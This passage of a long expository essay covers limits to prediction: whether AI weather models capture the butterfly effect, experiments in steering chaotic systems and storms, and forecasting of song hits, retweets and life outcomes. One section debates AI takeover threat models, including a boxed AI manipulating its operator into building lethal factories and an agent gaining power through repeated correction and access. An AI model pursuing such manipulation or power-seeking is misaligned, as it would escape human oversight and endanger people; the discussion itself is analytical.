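The most informative check was to feed the corrected states to a second AI model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather. If the corrections described the real atmosphere better, they should help any good model. They did help, but the gain in Pangu-Weather peaked at 21% on day four, when the gain in GraphCast was 62%, and some Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse. *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis* (Vonich and Hakim, 2024), an earlier study by the same researchers, fitted a single heatwave and found similar improvements in both models, so they thought the fit hardly depended on GraphCast's own faults. With 732 cases, they now accept that it corrects partly for errors in the starting data and partly for errors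 in GraphCast.

Some of the loss comes from transferring starting data between the models. Pangu-Weather takes in one moment of weather where GraphCast takes in two, lacks some of GraphCast's variables, and uses a finer grid. Even allowing for that, a 21% gain on day four shows that today's starting data contain errors that someone could in principle correct, but it doesn't confirm that the weather is predictable in the fourth week. A chaotic model can turn almost identical starting states into many different months of weather, so someone who already knows how the month went can search for a starting state that leads to the right one.

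### Small errors that fail to grow

The case for a longer limit also depends on whether small errors grow realistically in AI models. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, compared Pangu-Weather with ICON on a day in June 2021 with many thunderstorms over North America. They ran each model from several starting states that differed by a thousandth of the uncertainty in current data, and measured the energy of the differences between the resulting winds. This energy rose sharply within hours in ICON but grew only about threefold in three days in Pangu-Weather, by which time it was too small by a factor of about 100,000.

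When the initial differences were as large as today's uncertainties, the two models roughly agreed. Pangu-Weather's errors grew at nearly the same rate whatever their size, so an initial error a thousand times smaller stayed about a thousand times smaller. If the atmosphere behaved like that, good enough data would allow forecasts any distance ahead.

In their 2026 paper, Selz and Craig extended the test to six AI models with very different designs, including GraphCast. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no sign of a limit. Others seemed to have one, at about 15 days for GraphCast and 17 for NeuralGCM, which combines a neural network with conventional physics. But numerical noise from the computer caused these apparent limits. When Selz and Craig ran NeuralGCM on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip, its rapid early error growth disappeared.

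Selz and Craig blame the training data. The uncertainty in ERA5 and similar records is about a thousand times larger than the differences in the test, so a network cannot learn the effects of such small differences from them. They conclude that conventional models are more trustworthy on this question, and note that Vonich and Hakim hold the alternative view. Their comparison rests on a single starting date and uses one model to judge the others, but a limit that depends on which chip does the arithmetic cannot be a property of the atmosphere.

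The newest models do somewhat better. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared four AI models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one with ECMWF's physics-based equivalent. In all four, errors spread from small scales to large ones, as they should, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth at small scales poorly. The evidence for this weakness is limited, because at a scale of 400 km three of the models started with errors already about as large as they could get. Only NeuralGCM's errors started small enough to grow, and they didn't grow as expected. Chen and colleagues also used only one starting date, the same June day that Selz and Craig had chosen.

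### Coarser data, better forecasts

AI weather models forecast well and lack the butterfly effect. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the models forecast well partly because they lack it. They attribute both facts to coarse-graining, meaning that training data inevitably leave out small eddies, fast changes and some variables. A network trained on such data can learn the average effect of thunderstorms on large weather systems without simulating any thunderstorms, so it avoids the errors that simulating them would introduce.

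To test this, they used a simple set of equations devised by Lorenz, in which eight slow variables stand for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones for small-scale activity. They trained 12 identical networks on different versions of the data. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at every time step developed rapid error growth like that of the original equations, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. In the coarsest case, the Lyapunov exponent for the slow variables was about an eighth of its true value.

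Pangu-Weather allows a similar comparison because it has four separate networks, which advance the forecast by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network on its own, without retraining. As the time step shortened from 24 hours to one, small errors grew much faster, somewhat as they do in ICON, and the length of a useful forecast fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

This fits the coarse-graining account, but at least part of the fall could have a simpler explanation. The 24-hour network reaches its horizon after about nine steps, while the one-hour network takes 48 steps to cover two days. Each step adds some error from the network itself, so a network that takes many more steps would lose accuracy sooner even without a butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that the one-hour network has the real butterfly effect. Its errors don't always grow fastest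 where it rains, and it produces more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains.

Researchers have also trained networks to run backwards, from today's weather to yesterday's. Friction and mixing erase traces of the past, so reversing the equations of a physics-based model makes tiny errors grow enormous almost at once. Yet the backward predictions of a network trained on ERA5 data remained useful up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for a network of the same design. The backward network appears to have learned to simulate an atmosphere that is smoother and more reversible than the real one.

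That matters for Vonich and Hakim's result, because GraphCast learned from the same kind of data. In a smoothed atmosphere where small errors stay small, it should be easier to find a starting state whose forecast follows the known weather for a month. Vonich and Hakim would answer that the fitted forecasts matched the real large-scale weather, so perhaps the smoothed version is accurate at large scales and the physics-based models exaggerate the influence of thunderstorms. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also caution that an AI model isn't wrong merely because it disagrees with a numerical one. The conventional limit seems more likely to be right, since it has a known physical mechanism and several physics-based models agree on it to within about a week. A forecast issued in advance that proved skilful in its fourth week would be strong evidence against that limit.

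### How far forecasts reach now

ECMWF began using an AI model operationally in February 2025, and other forecasting centres are following. Chen and colleagues note that, by common measures of accuracy, AI models have outperformed the best physics-based ones at lead times of up to ten days. Once trained, they also run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. But the lead time at which a single forecast stops being useful has so far hardly changed. It is 9.3 days for Pangu-Weather, while Penn State's figure from before these models existed was nine to ten days.

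Like astronomers, forecasters can predict somewhat further ahead by running a model many times from slightly different states, partly because averaging the runs cancels some of the random error. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2015 estimate that such forecasts keep some skill for up to about 23 days. Because AI models need so little computing power, forecasters can do many more runs. But they need to watch for extremes, because Hassanzadeh and colleagues list an inability to forecast unprecedented events among the known faults of AI models, and such events often do the most harm.

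Ten days is long enough for many practical purposes. ECMWF's physics-based forecasts predicted the exceptional Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021 at least seven days in advance, though they underestimated how hot it would get. With that much warning, the chaotic nature of weather did not excuse a city that did nothing to protect its elderly residents.

### Why the climate stays predictable

Beyond the two-week limit, the long-run average for the time of year may still be very informative, and scientists can often predict how that average will change.

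A weather forecast depends on the atmosphere's starting state, and chaos gradually makes that information useless. The climate, meaning the long-run statistics of the weather, depends mostly on conditions that persist or change predictably, such as the amount of sunlight at each latitude and the heat stored in the oceans. In January, a forecaster can't tell whether it will rain in Chicago on 20 July, but can say that the day will probably be warmer than 20 January. Two runs of a climate model that start from slightly different states soon have storms on different days, but over many simulated years their average temperatures and number of storms are nearly the same.

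Seasonal forecasts use ocean temperatures, which change much more slowly than air temperatures. When the eastern tropical Pacific is unusually warm, as it is during an El Niño, it stays that way for months and changes the odds of a wet winter in places thousands of kilometres away. Forecasters can therefore say that a wet winter is more likely than usual, but not which days will be wet. Over decades, greenhouse gases keep more heat near the surface, which raises average temperatures and makes heatwaves more frequent.

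Climate forecasts also have limits, but mostly for reasons other than chaos. A climate model can misjudge how clouds respond to warming, and running it a thousand times won't reveal the mistake, just as rerunning a model of Mercury's orbit won't reveal that it leaves out relativity. Future emissions also depend on what people decide. AI models trained on detailed climate simulations can closely reproduce the statistics of those simulations, but forecasting global warming requires predicting how the climate responds to an outside push. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that simplified models with missing variables have failed to reproduce this kind of response.

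A woman who drives to work instead of walking stirs the air behind her car. If Lorenz was right, this may be enough to change which towns have storms a month later. Neither she nor any forecaster can know which towns, or whether the change will do more harm than good. (Choosing small disturbances to steer the weather is a separate question.) Her exhaust also adds carbon dioxide to the air, which makes heatwaves very slightly more likely for many years. The direction of that effect is known, and she could have learned about it from ordinary news coverage.

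## Steering a system that cannot be predicted

A chaotic system magnifies small pushes as much as it magnifies small errors. Someone who watches such a system and keeps correcting it may therefore bring about an outcome that nobody could have forecast at the start. This is the most serious objection to the claim that chaos limits what an intelligent agent can do. According to this objection, the physics of chaos is correct, but an agent's power does not depend on long-range forecasts.

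A juggler can balance a broom on her palm without knowing which way it will lean in ten seconds, because she only has to see which way it is leaning now and move her hand.

### Waiting for the system to come close

In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke, of the University of Maryland, published a similar method for controlling chaotic systems. It uses periodic orbits, which are paths that repeat exactly. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many of them. They are unstable, so a system slightly off one of them moves away, but it keeps passing close to them as it wanders.

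The number that doubles daily in the earlier example has an orbit of this kind. Doubling 1/3 gives 2/3, and doubling 2/3 gives 4/3, which becomes 1/3 again once the whole-number part drops out. Suppose a controller wants the number to keep alternating between these two values, but can add or subtract at most 0.01 a day.

She first works out that, near the orbit, if today's number is off from 1/3 by an amount e, tomorrow's will be off from 2/3 by 2e. Her largest push, 0.01, is too small to help while the number is far away, so she waits until it comes within 0.005 of one of the two values, which takes about 100 days on average. Tomorrow's error would then be at most 0.01, so she subtracts 2e to cancel it. She does the same every day from then on. Halving her largest push would roughly double the wait.

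In a laboratory she would usually adjust a setting, such as a voltage, instead of moving the system directly. If the system has several variables, it usually approaches an unstable orbit along some directions and leaves it along others, so she need not put it exactly on the orbit. She changes the setting just enough to put the next state on an approaching direction, and the system then moves toward the orbit on its own. She can learn all this from records of past behaviour, without knowing the equations.

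Suppose her readings can be wrong by 0.001. A forecaster with the same instrument would lose track of the number after about eight days. For the controller, an error of 0.001 today becomes a miss of 0.002 tomorrow, but she then takes another reading, so the number stays within 0.002 of the orbit indefinitely and she never needs a push bigger than 0.006. If she could read the number only every third day, the miss could grow to 0.008 before she noticed, and cancelling it could take a push of 0.018, which she can't make.

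If the aim is only to keep a system from behaving in an unwanted way, the corrections can be weaker than the disturbances they counteract. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) applies this idea to Lorenz's simple model of convection, in which random noise of up to 0.080 could carry the system into an unwanted pattern of motion. Corrections of at most 0.055 were enough to prevent this.

### Staying on one wing of the butterfly

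The same three-variable Lorenz model traces a path shaped like a butterfly. The path loops around one wing for a while, then crosses to the other at times that are hard to predict. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tried to keep the path on one wing.

One run of the model stood in for nature. The controller had only measurements of this run, which arrived every eight time steps (one loop takes about 75) and contained random errors. From the measurements it made three slightly different estimates of the current state and ran a forecast from each. If any forecast crossed to the other wing, the controller gave nature a tiny push at each of the next seven steps. It based the direction of the push on the difference between a forecast that crossed and one that stayed. The cycle repeated with the next measurement.

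Without control, the system crossed to the other wing after about 2.3 loops on average. With forecasts of four loops and pushes of size 0.05, Miyoshi and Sun kept it on one wing for 8,000 steps, or more than 100 loops. They repeated the experiment 40 times for each combination of forecast length, push size and choice of variables. With the longest forecasts, pushing only one variable worked well with pushes just above 0.04, about 3% of the typical measurement error. A single push of that size often failed to prevent an upcoming crossing, but the effects of repeated pushes added up.

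Steering still requires forecasting. Success rates were very low when the forecasts covered less than 2.5 loops, but a constantly renewed forecast of four loops can be enough to control a hundred loops. Pushes of 0.02 were mostly too weak, while very large pushes did harm when the controller reacted to false alarms. Pushes in random directions were ineffective.

In *Control Simulation Experiments of Extreme Events with the Lorenz-96 Model*, Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2022) moved on to a model with 40 variables, which represent the weather at 40 places around a circle of latitude. Forecast errors in this model double about every two days. They defined extreme events so that about two occurred each year, and tried to prevent them over a simulated century by pushing the simulated weather. They prevented nearly all of them when they took measurements every six hours, forecast at least four days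 ahead, and used pushes larger than half the typical error in their estimate of the weather. Even the worst combination of short forecasts and weak pushes prevented over 40%.

Pushing only the place where the forecast showed the extreme prevented more than 60% of events, compared with about 20% for one place chosen at random. Pushing the 11 places centred on the threatened one worked as well as pushing all 40. The controller prevented fewer events and used more energy when measurements came once a day instead of every six hours.

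### Rain and typhoons

People tried to steer storms long before they had such methods. In 1961 an aircraft dropped silver iodide into Hurricane Esther, and a second aircraft then measured weaker winds near the eye. The American government's Project Stormfury continued seeding experiments until the early 1980s without confirming that seeding worked. Hurricanes strengthen and weaken by themselves, so one storm weakening after seeding is little evidence that the seeding caused it.

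Simulations allow a fairer comparison, and Japan now funds many of them through a research programme. The programme looks for ways to make heavy rainfall less intense by 2050, according to *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026). In *A Control Simulation Experiment for August 2014 Severe Rainfall Event*, Maejima and Miyoshi (2022) simulated the storm that caused landslides in Hiroshima and killed 77 people. In the model, 210 mm of rain fell in six hours at the worst-hit point. An hour of small pushes, none changing the wind by more than 0.1 metres per second at a time, cut this to 118 mm. But the pushes altered every variable at every point of the model's grid, which Maejima and Miyoshi accept no engineer could do.

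The most detailed test comes from Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*. They criticize earlier work on storm control for comparing simulations with and without an intervention, which assumes that the storm's natural development is known in advance. Their controller worked from imperfect measurements and one-hour forecasts. Every hour for three days, it chose where to remove water vapour from the air just above the sea, mostly about 250 km from the storm's centre. This reduced the moisture reaching the thunderstorms around the eye. They tried six settings, from drying nearly the whole surrounding area to drying only a few spots, and the storm weakened in all but the one that dried the least.

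An earlier study concluded that weakening a storm by cooling the ocean would require treating about 100,000 square kilometres. Some of Sawada and colleagues' successful interventions covered less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time, but they would require cutting evaporation from the sea in those areas by roughly a quarter to a half and moving the intervention as the storm turned. The controller also received hourly measurements from every second grid point, or every 10 km, far denser than any real network over the open ocean. Its forecasts used the same model that generated the storm, so they contained no errors from incorrect physics. Sawada and colleagues tested a single idealized storm and say that their aim was not to show that such storms are controllable.

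Steering works very well in small models, and in realistic ones the difficulty is now engineering rather than prediction. Hiraga, Mbugua and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical experiments of cloud seeding for mitigating localization of heavy rainfall*, start from the engineering side by simulating cloud seeding, a technique people can already use.

### Plans that survive surprises

AI Impacts argues that an advanced AI could not plan a long chain of events from one small action, because at some point the chain must pass through something chaotic, and no intelligence could predict what happens after that. The group calls arguments that depend on such plans ridiculous. In one story that people sometimes tell, an AI locked in a box says something to its operator, who then speaks to the next person she meets in a slightly different tone of voice. This starts a chain of events too intricate for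 any human to follow, which ends in factories that can kill everyone. Human brains probably introduce chaos at many points in such a chain, since the chaos in networks of neurons typically has a Lyapunov time of less than a second.

This seems right about the story as told, in which the AI speaks once and then has no further influence. The plan would almost certainly fail even without chaos. If it needed 20 people to react in a particular way, and each independently had an even chance of doing so, it would succeed about once in a million attempts.

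Critics reply that no capable agent would choose this plan. It could pay someone to do a job, check whether the job was done, and hire somebody else if it wasn't. Expert pinball players likewise keep the ball where they can control it, and some critics add that a player who needed the points would tamper with the machine. Critics also object that the argument from chaos would rule out things people have already done. People live among the same chaotic systems and have still built cities and landed on the Moon. Chaos would protect people from a superintelligence only if people had already discovered nearly everything predictable about the world, or if every route to power included a step that nobody could predict or correct, and nobody has shown that either condition holds.

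The two sides disagree less than they seem to. AI Impacts says that few people's worries about AI depend on the story of the boxed system, and points out that anyone controlling the weather would have to adjust the inputs daily as the uncertainty grew. The two sides still disagree about how much an agent can steer in a world where other agents are steering too. Unlike a storm, a rival company or a government resists, and it may not need to be as clever as the agent if it can react sooner or cut off the agent's access.

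Speed can also replace intelligence. The hot plasma in a fusion reactor may drift into the wall within milliseconds, and a fairly simple controller prevents this by adjusting the magnets thousands of times a second. If the hard part is getting access to the system and measuring it quickly, far greater intelligence may help an AI less than people expect, and an AI that has access and fast measurements may achieve a lot without being superintelligent.

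### Does intelligence matter less in the long run?

AI Impacts summarizes a related argument by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman. They claim that reaching the best possible performance takes more skill for short-term goals, where detailed prediction is possible, than for long-term goals, where even the best performers rely on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If they are right, an AI running a company might have little advantage over a human chief executive who uses AI advisers for short-term tasks.

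AI Impacts agrees only in part. It thinks that how chaotic or complex a task is matters as well as how long it takes. It also doubts that the best performance takes less skill in chaotic conditions, since good rules of thumb are hard to find. But each further increase in intelligence brings less benefit in such conditions. If chief executives must trade some intelligence for charisma, that would also explain the Swedish figures. AI Impacts therefore expects the gap between a superintelligence and people with AI advisers to be smaller than one might think, but not close to zero.

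The Swedish data are weak evidence because they show who gets these jobs, not who does them well. The bigger problem is that many long-term goals break down into short-term ones. A company that wants to lead its market in ten years can adjust its prices every week, and an AI that did this slightly better would keep that advantage week after week. Barak and Edelman's claim is more convincing where feedback comes late or a decision is hard to reverse. A firm that builds a factory may learn only after five years that it chose the wrong country, too late to reverse the decision.

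### Answering for what one could have corrected

A ship's captain cannot forecast tomorrow's gusts, but she is still responsible if her ship runs onto rocks, because to avoid them she only had to notice that the ship was drifting and turn the wheel.

The same goes for the hospital scheduling system that postpones a knee operation. When it sets the new date, it may be unable to predict that the patient's knee will become infected. But if it receives his temperature every morning and can bring the operation forward, a forecast of a day or two is enough once a fever appears, and the system is responsible if it does nothing. An agent's responsibility can therefore extend well past its predictability horizon, as long as it keeps receiving information and can still change the result.

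This makes the worry about unlimited responsibility harder to dismiss, though continued access also has limits. To prevent the injury to the child whose family moved house, the system would have to keep watching a job candidate who was never its patient and interfere in where she lives. A hospital that declines to build such a system is respecting her privacy, and few people would call it negligent.

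Steering also changes what an agent can know about its effect on the weather. In Sun and colleagues' model, random pushes, like those a passing car gives the air, left extreme events as common as before. The controller's pushes, each meant to prevent a particular event, made them rarer. Someone who could weaken real rain over Hiroshima might likewise see from the forecasts that it would fall on the next valley instead. If people there drowned, that person could hardly use the chaotic nature of weather as an excuse. Miyoshi and Sun want social, ethical and legal agreement before anyone tries this outside a computer.

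## Hit songs, viral posts and life outcomes

A song becomes a hit only once, so it is hard to tell whether it succeeded because it was good or because it was lucky. Meteorologists can run a simulated atmosphere twice from nearly the same state. In 2006 three researchers at Columbia University did something similar with real people by setting up several copies of a small music market and letting the same songs compete in each. Most other social outcomes have only one history to study, and forecasters have to work out from it how much of their error comes from luck and how much from missing data.

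### Eight copies of one market

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment known as Music Lab, which had 14,341 participants, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers. They could listen to 48 songs by bands they didn't know, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world.

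The participants who saw no counts chose independently, so each song's share of their downloads served as a measure of its quality. Success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in this group, with popular songs taking a larger share of downloads and unpopular songs a smaller one.

Success was also less repeatable. A song's share of the downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. The best songs rarely flopped and the worst rarely became hits, but the songs in between could have almost any level of success.

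The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, participants in the eight worlds saw a single list with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much more noticeable. Success was more unequal and less predictable the second time.

A simple model shows how this can happen even when two songs are equally good. Suppose songs A and B start with one download each, and each new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. The first listener is equally likely to pick either. If she picks A, it has two of the three downloads, so the next listener picks A with a probability of two thirds. A's share eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0 to 100%. Real listeners also have their own tastes, which is presumably why the best songs in Music Lab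 did well in most worlds.

*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment, with 12,207 participants, in which researchers inverted the songs' popularity ranking and showed people the false version. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

Salganik and colleagues conclude that markets like this have inherent limits on prediction, however much skill or information the forecaster has. Their experiment supports a slightly weaker claim. The worlds had the same songs and, on average, the same kind of audience, so knowing more about either would not have helped anyone predict which song would win in which world. But each world had different listeners arriving in a different order, and someone who knew each listener's taste and when they would arrive might have predicted much more. No record company will ever have that information, so the limit is at least practical.

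### Skill, luck and R²

To compare forecasts of songs, tweets and school grades, researchers often use a score called R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared errors from always predicting the average).

A perfect forecast has an R² of 1, and a forecast no better than predicting the average has an R² of 0, so R² drops to zero at the predictability horizon. Middling scores overstate accuracy because the formula squares the errors. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is still 89% as large as it would be from predicting the average every time.

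Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, use R² to separate missing information from chance. They write success as

s = f(q) + ε,

where q stands for "skill", f is the rule that turns skill into success, and ε is luck. They define skill very broadly, as every stable quality of a product or person that affects success, including how well it suits the moment. Luck is whatever varies independently of those qualities.

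A forecaster who knew q and f exactly would make errors only because of luck, so her R² would be 1 minus luck's share of the total variance. This is the highest R² anyone could achieve. Real forecasters do worse because they measure skill badly or have the wrong rule. If the best possible R² were 0.9 and a real forecaster managed 0.5, missing information would account for 40% of the variance and luck for 10%. But we can observe only the 0.5, so we can't tell how much of the remaining variance is due to luck.

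### Retweets before they happen

Martin and colleagues looked for the limit of prediction on Twitter, where they had far more data than researchers have on most social processes. They collected 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to one of 100 popular English-language websites, then tried to predict how many retweets each would get using only information available before it was posted. Fewer than 3% of the tweets reached ten retweets.

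A model that used a tweet's content and the past popularity of its link predicted the tweet's success with an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the person tweeting, such as the number of followers, brought R² close to 0.2. Adding the success of that person's earlier tweets raised it to 0.42, and to 0.48 for the 183 million tweets with complete data. The best earlier study had reached about 0.34. Past success alone predicted nearly as well as all the information combined.

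Martin and colleagues take this last result as a sign that most of the remaining error is due to chance, since adding more data hardly helped. But all their data described the tweet or its author. Other data, such as which followers were looking at their phones when it was posted, might have helped a lot.

They also point to the earlier study's forecasts, which explained only about a third of the variation between individual tweets but matched the averages almost perfectly. Missing information could explain this too. In a town where it rains on 40% of days, someone who forecasts a 40% chance of rain every day gets the average right, but could forecast individual days better by looking at the clouds.

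To estimate the ceiling on prediction, Martin and colleagues simulated posts spreading through a network of seven million users. Each post started with one user, and everyone who received it passed it to each of their contacts with a fixed probability. They ran eight billion of these cascades, including 1,000 for every combination of starting user and infectiousness (the average number of new people each user passes the post to). Because they knew the starting user and infectiousness exactly, any differences among the 1,000 cascades for each combination were due to chance.

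When all posts were equally infectious, the best possible R² was 0.93 at the settings that resembled Twitter. When infectiousness varied by 15% from post to post, the best R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster knew how infectious each post was. Martin and colleagues think R² fell because more posts were then highly infectious, and those posts vary most in final size. Errors in estimating infectiousness lowered R² further. In one setting, it fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error grew from 20% to 30%.

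They conclude that the real ceiling is probably not far above their score of 0.48. The simulation can't establish this, because it only shows how unpredictable a cascade would be if each user decided at random whether to pass a post on. A real user's decision depends on her mood, her friends and what else is on her screen, and nobody knows how much of that a better-informed forecaster could learn.

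### Watching a post take off

In *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014) watched posts spread for a while and then predicted what would happen next. This is easier than predicting a post's final reach before anyone has seen it.

Cheng and colleagues used 150,572 photos that people had uploaded to Facebook in June 2013 and others had reshared at least five times. After seeing a photo's first five reshares, they predicted whether it would reach ten. In these data, about half of the photos that reach any given size go on to double, so guessing would be right about half the time. Their predictions were right 79.5% of the time. Using only the speed of the early spread, they were right 78% of the time, compared with 56% using only the photo's content. Predictions were also more accurate for larger cascades, so it was easier to predict whether a photo with 25 reshares would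 reach 50 than whether one with five would reach ten.

Facebook provided a natural experiment similar to Music Lab, because different people often upload the same picture. Cheng and colleagues found 983 groups of identical photos, and usually one or a few copies in a group spread widely while many did not. But after seeing how each copy started to spread, they could pick the most successful of ten copies about half the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

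The two-song model explains how both results can be true: early choices are random, but they largely determine the final shares. Before anyone has chosen, the best forecast of song A's final share is one half, with an R² of zero. After n listeners, the best forecast is A's current share, with an R² of n/(n + 2), which is 0.33 after one listener and 0.83 after ten.

Martin and colleagues call this kind of forecast "peeking" and object that it predicts later success from early success, which doesn't help anyone decide what to create. They are right, but it can still help people stop something harmful from spreading. A woman who posts a false rumour about her neighbour can't know whether ten people or a million will read it, but the platform can see that the rumour is spreading unusually fast while there is still time to slow it down.

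### Six outcomes at the age of fifteen

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict what happens in people's lives. The contest used data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers had visited the families repeatedly until the child was nine, interviewing parents and teachers and testing the children. This produced 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families.

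The teams had to predict six outcomes when the child was 15: the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), material hardship in the household, eviction, whether the child's main carer had been laid off, and whether the carer had taken part in job training. The organizers gave the teams the outcomes for half of the families to train their models, and scored the predictions on families from the other half.

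None of the 160 teams predicted the outcomes well. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The organizers also tried a model with only four variables: the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was nine. It scored only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many of the others.

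The teams used a wide variety of methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and they tended to fail on the same families. Poor technique is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. More than 750 journal articles had drawn on the same study, so either social scientists understand these families less well than they thought, or understanding how lives go in general isn't enough to predict how a particular life will go.

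### Bella, Charles, Lola and Hennessey

To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They chose many families whose children had much better or worse grades than the winning model had predicted. The main interviewer for each family didn't know the prediction or the grade, so they wouldn't look for a story that fit them.

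Lundberg and colleagues divide prediction error into irreducible error and learning error. Suppose 100 children have the same answers to every question in the study, and their grades average 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 4. The best prediction for each of them is 3.0, and the spread of their actual grades around it is irreducible error. If the model predicts 2.8, the difference of 0.2 is learning error. The two parts, squared and averaged over everyone, add up to the total error.

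The interviews suggested three sources of irreducible error. Some important events happened after the last measurement. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood until her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to fail at school. Charles had a predicted average of 3.15 but got 1.75, because that term he attended online school from the basement and played video games. His mother then moved him back upstairs, and his grades recovered.

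Other facts were available at the time, but the study's questions didn't cover them. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was small, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning and her grandparents helped her get into a better school. Her grade average was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04.

Sometimes the study included the right question, but the answer options were too crude. At age nine, Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest option, but the two had physical fights and her mother sometimes called the police. The model predicted 2.71, and Hennessey got 1.25.

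More questions might have captured Lola's neighbour and Hennessey's fights, but they would also have made learning harder. Even if all 12,942 variables had been yes-or-no answers, they would have allowed 2^12,942 combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. The teams had grades for only 2,121 children to learn from. With so few examples, a model can't reliably determine which differences between families matter, and every additional question creates more chances for error.

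These stories don't show that the forecasts would have been accurate with the missing facts. Many children lose a parent or play video games all term without failing at school, so a fact that seems to explain one child's outcome in hindsight can be of little use for predicting another's. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that they thought would have made the predictions much better.

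### Whole populations and language models

An obvious remedy is to use data on far more people, with models that can learn from it. In 2023, researchers in Denmark and the United States introduced life2vec, a neural network trained on Danish population records. It processes the events of a person's life in order, much as a language model processes the words of a text. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) cites it among methods that "begin to allow high accuracy".

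Others have used language models directly. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) describes a way to turn official records into text so that pretrained models can predict who will move house. In *LifeSentence* (2026), Liu, Xi and colleagues adapted a 24-billion-parameter language model to survey data. They hoped that what the model had already learned about human lives would make up for the small samples in most surveys.

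The most useful test so far is a Dutch contest called PreFer, because life2vec and a language model competed there against older methods on the same data. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Entrants had to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using information from 2020 or earlier. One part of the contest used official records of the work, income, housing and families of nearly six million people, in many cases going back to the mid-1990s. The other used a detailed survey, with known outcomes for only 1,382 people.

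With the official records, the best model in PreFer identified 64% of the people who had a child, but only 55% of the people it predicted would have a child did. PreFer combined these two percentages into a score called F1, which is 1 for a perfect model. The best model scored 0.59.

The winning model was a collection of decision trees, a well-established technique. Adapted versions of life2vec and of a language model each scored 0.57. Training on more than about 100,000 of the four million people in the training set hardly helped. Detailed information about each person did improve predictions, since a basic model that used little more than age, sex, education, partner and existing children scored only 0.19.

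The survey did better, with a top F1 score of 0.76, partly because its sample had a larger share of new parents, which makes a high F1 easier to achieve. After Sivak and colleagues matched the two samples, the score fell to 0.63, still slightly above that of the official records. The survey's most valuable information was whether and when people intended to have a child, which the tax and housing records of four million people could not replace. A model that used only this information scored 0.64 before the matching.

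The newest kinds of model have not yet clearly raised accuracy. The submissions date from 2024, and both AI models and the computing power available to researchers have grown a great deal since then, so a rerun might go differently. The main reason to doubt this is that the five best models, despite using very different methods, all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child, which suggests that the records lacked the necessary information.

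### What would prove a limit

Yan and Rahal argue that we can never learn from low scores like these how predictable life is. A forecast can fail because the model is wrong, because someone measured the outcome badly, or because important facts are missing or inaccurate. Better research could in principle remove all of these errors, leaving only aleatoric error, which comes from real randomness. But we could measure aleatoric error only if we knew that the other errors were gone, and we never know that. Yan and Rahal therefore say that an outcome is hard to predict only relative to particular data and methods.

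By this standard, Lundberg and colleagues' term "irreducible error" is misleading, because the error is irreducible only as long as the study's questions stay the same. Some of it might have disappeared if the study had asked about helpful neighbours. A forecast's accuracy sets a minimum for how predictable an outcome is, so a poor forecast doesn't prove that the outcome can't be predicted well.

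Yan and Rahal go too far, though, in suggesting that we can learn nothing about the limit itself. Repetition is one source of evidence, because if the same starting conditions lead to different outcomes, no knowledge of those conditions could have predicted which would occur. The more closely the conditions match, the stronger the evidence. Music Lab gave each group of listeners the same songs, but the groups were alike only on average. We can't get this kind of evidence for childhoods, or for the elections and wars in forecasting contests, because we can't rerun them.

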